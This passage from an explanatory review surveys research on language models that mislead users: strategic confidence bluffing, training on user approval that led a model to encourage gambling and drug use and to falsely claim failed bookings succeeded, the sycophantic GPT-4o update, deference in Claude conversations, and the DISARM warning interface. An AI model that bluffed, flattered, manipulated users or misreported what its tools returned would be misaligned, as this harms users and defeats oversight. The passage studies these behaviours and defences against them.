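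When the model's own estimates gave one report a higher payoff than the other, it chose that report 95 percent of the time. Its restraint therefore seems to come more from pessimism about the user than from reluctance to mislead her. (The model gave the estimates and the report in the same answer, so it may have partly fitted the estimates to its choice.) If this is right, a model that understood users better would mislead them more. Azaria and colleagues' adviser likewise kept more of the benefit for itself when it had a more accurate model of the drivers.

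### Confidence in real answers

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chances. Arghal and colleagues gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions and asked each one twice, once plainly and once as part of the game. They collected 1,088 pairs of answers.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 72.6% | 66.5% |
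| Extra confidence in correct answers, compared with wrong ones | 28.5 points | 13.9 points |
| Correct when confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers rather than higher confidence, and the researchers couldn't identify why the game made the answers worse. The third row is stronger evidence of distortion. A user could still learn something from the model's confidence, but the difference in confidence between its right and wrong answers shrank by about half. In the game, the model reported exactly 100 percent confidence more than half the time.

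### What the bluffing costs the user

Using the bluffing rates from the first test, Arghal and colleagues calculated that a user who takes the reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent. About 71 percent of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed.

A single round with a less able agent shows why. One in five of its tasks is easy, and the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task, so an honest agent is worth an average of 0.05 per task. If the agent bluffs on 56 percent of its hard tasks, a trusting user loses 0.45 on each of those and ends up an average of 0.15 per task worse off than with no agent. A user who knows about the bluffing can work out that high confidence means only a 37 percent chance of success, so she does every task herself. She avoids the loss but also forgoes the 0.05, because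 she can no longer tell from the reports which tasks are easy.

A larger share of able agents reduces the harm but does not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user is better off with an agent only if more than 64 percent of agents are able. Even if all of them are able, she loses 36 percent of the possible gains.

### Training on users' approval

A model can also learn to mislead people without being told to act strategically. In their 2024 experiments, Williams and Carroll started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained by its developer to behave safely. They had it talk to simulated users, then trained it towards the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth, and repeated this process. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users to gamble, steal and use drugs if those users rewarded encouragement.

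In another setting, users asked the model to book a flight or a table, and the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

When the model learned to target the 2 percent of users who were susceptible, it had a profile of each user. The profiles described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model had to learn that the profiles mattered, but it didn't have to work out who was susceptible. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations may hold similar information.

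Williams and Carroll also tested weaker clues. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to encourage users who liked red and to give proper advice to those who liked blue. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the model had to identify susceptible users from the rest of the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

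In these variants, half the users were susceptible, which makes targeting easier. Suppose a clue appears in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of conversations with other users. If half of all users are susceptible, a user who shows the clue has a 79 percent chance of being susceptible. If only 2 percent of users are susceptible, the chance is 7 percent. Harmful encouragement would then usually reach someone who rates it badly, so a model would need much better clues for targeting to be worthwhile.

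The researchers' safeguards had mixed results. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of it instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests, but even when it made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

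The same behaviour appeared in a larger, 27-billion-parameter model. But other language models simulated the users, and the researchers had designed some of these users to reward bad advice. The experiments also provide little evidence about building trust now to exploit it later. Most conversations lasted one or two turns, and when Williams and Carroll tried up to ten, training became unstable and the harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

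### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Five months later, a deployed chatbot showed a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

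The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of memory and more recent data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report the effect of removing each change separately, so the episode doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

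It does show how such behaviour can pass a company's checks. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and released the update anyway. A trial that measures users' approval can't detect that a model has become too good at winning approval. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

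The company also planned to change the reward. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before the longer account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and announced that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A longer view removes the reward for flattery that users come to regret. But in Oberman's theory of cultivated reliance, a longer view also makes dependence worth building, so the change helps only if dependence doesn't by itself raise the satisfaction users report.

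### Deference in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of deference in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Language models rated each conversation, and the researchers worked from summaries to protect users' privacy.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that didn't reflect their values. Among severe cases, those involving false beliefs were the most common, at 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and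 less than 1 percent of those about software.

These figures depend on the model that rated the conversations. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, from none to severe. A rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases. The rates for rare categories are therefore less certain than their narrow margins of error suggest.

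Many users asked Claude to decide for them whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or exactly what to write in a message. Claude often gave a definite verdict or a complete script, and users usually accepted it. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, and many regretted it immediately. The most dependent users asked about almost everything, including whether to shower or eat first.

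Such conversations are evidence of dependence, but they don't show that Claude caused it or was rewarded for causing it. Someone in a crisis may already be looking for an authority to follow. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to doctors. They found that worrying conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause could be a change in who gives feedback or in how much people trust AI.

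Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these kinds of harm. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential for harm. A chatbot trained on user ratings or on the preference model's scores could therefore be rewarded for validating people and deciding for them.

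This shows an incentive to give people answers that invite deference when they ask for them, but not an incentive to make people more dependent. In Oberman's theory, people approve more of the same answer once they rely on the adviser. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare their ratings of similar answers as their reliance grew. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether one conversation made a person more reliant in the next.

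### Exposing manipulation during a conversation

Warning people while a chatbot is trying to steer them may help. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 people in the United States. Each participant asked a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice on a topic such as managing money. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to steer people towards a harmful goal, such as making risky financial decisions, without revealing it.

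About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labeled each reply that used a manipulative tactic. These participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden goal it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Agreement with the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points in the ordinary window and by 3.3 points with DISARM, 78 percent less. Trust in the chatbot's good intentions averaged 5.0 on a seven-point scale without the disclosures and 3.5 with them.

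The disclosures had a smaller effect on whether people planned to act on the advice than on whether they thought the chatbot was ethical or well-intentioned. People with DISARM still cooperated without resistance in about 40 percent of their messages. When they pushed back, they usually argued with the content of the advice, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent of messages.

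Smith and colleagues chose topics on which each participant started with low agreement and low confidence. Ratings picked for being low tend to rise when people give them again, so some of the increase in both groups may not have been caused by the chatbot. If so, the disclosures may have blocked more than 78 percent of its influence. On the other hand, people who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may have been unwilling to admit that it had changed their minds.

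Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether such warnings would also discourage people from following good advice, as Li and colleagues' warning about an overconfident AI did. DISARM didn't improve the advice itself. Participants could protect themselves from a bad adviser, like the user in the Confidence Game who knows that the agent bluffs, but the warning didn't give them the information an honest adviser would have provided.

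The larger obstacle is detecting the manipulation. DISARM took its labels from the chatbot's own plan, which had to name a tactic and goal before each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies this way and agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's labels agreed with theirs hardly better than chance.

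A chatbot that learned during training to manipulate users may not write down a plan to do so. When Williams and Carroll had one of their trained models reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it was openly willing to deceive people for their own benefit, and a system like DISARM could have flagged that reasoning. In other cases, a reader would have found little sign in the reasoning that the advice was harmful.
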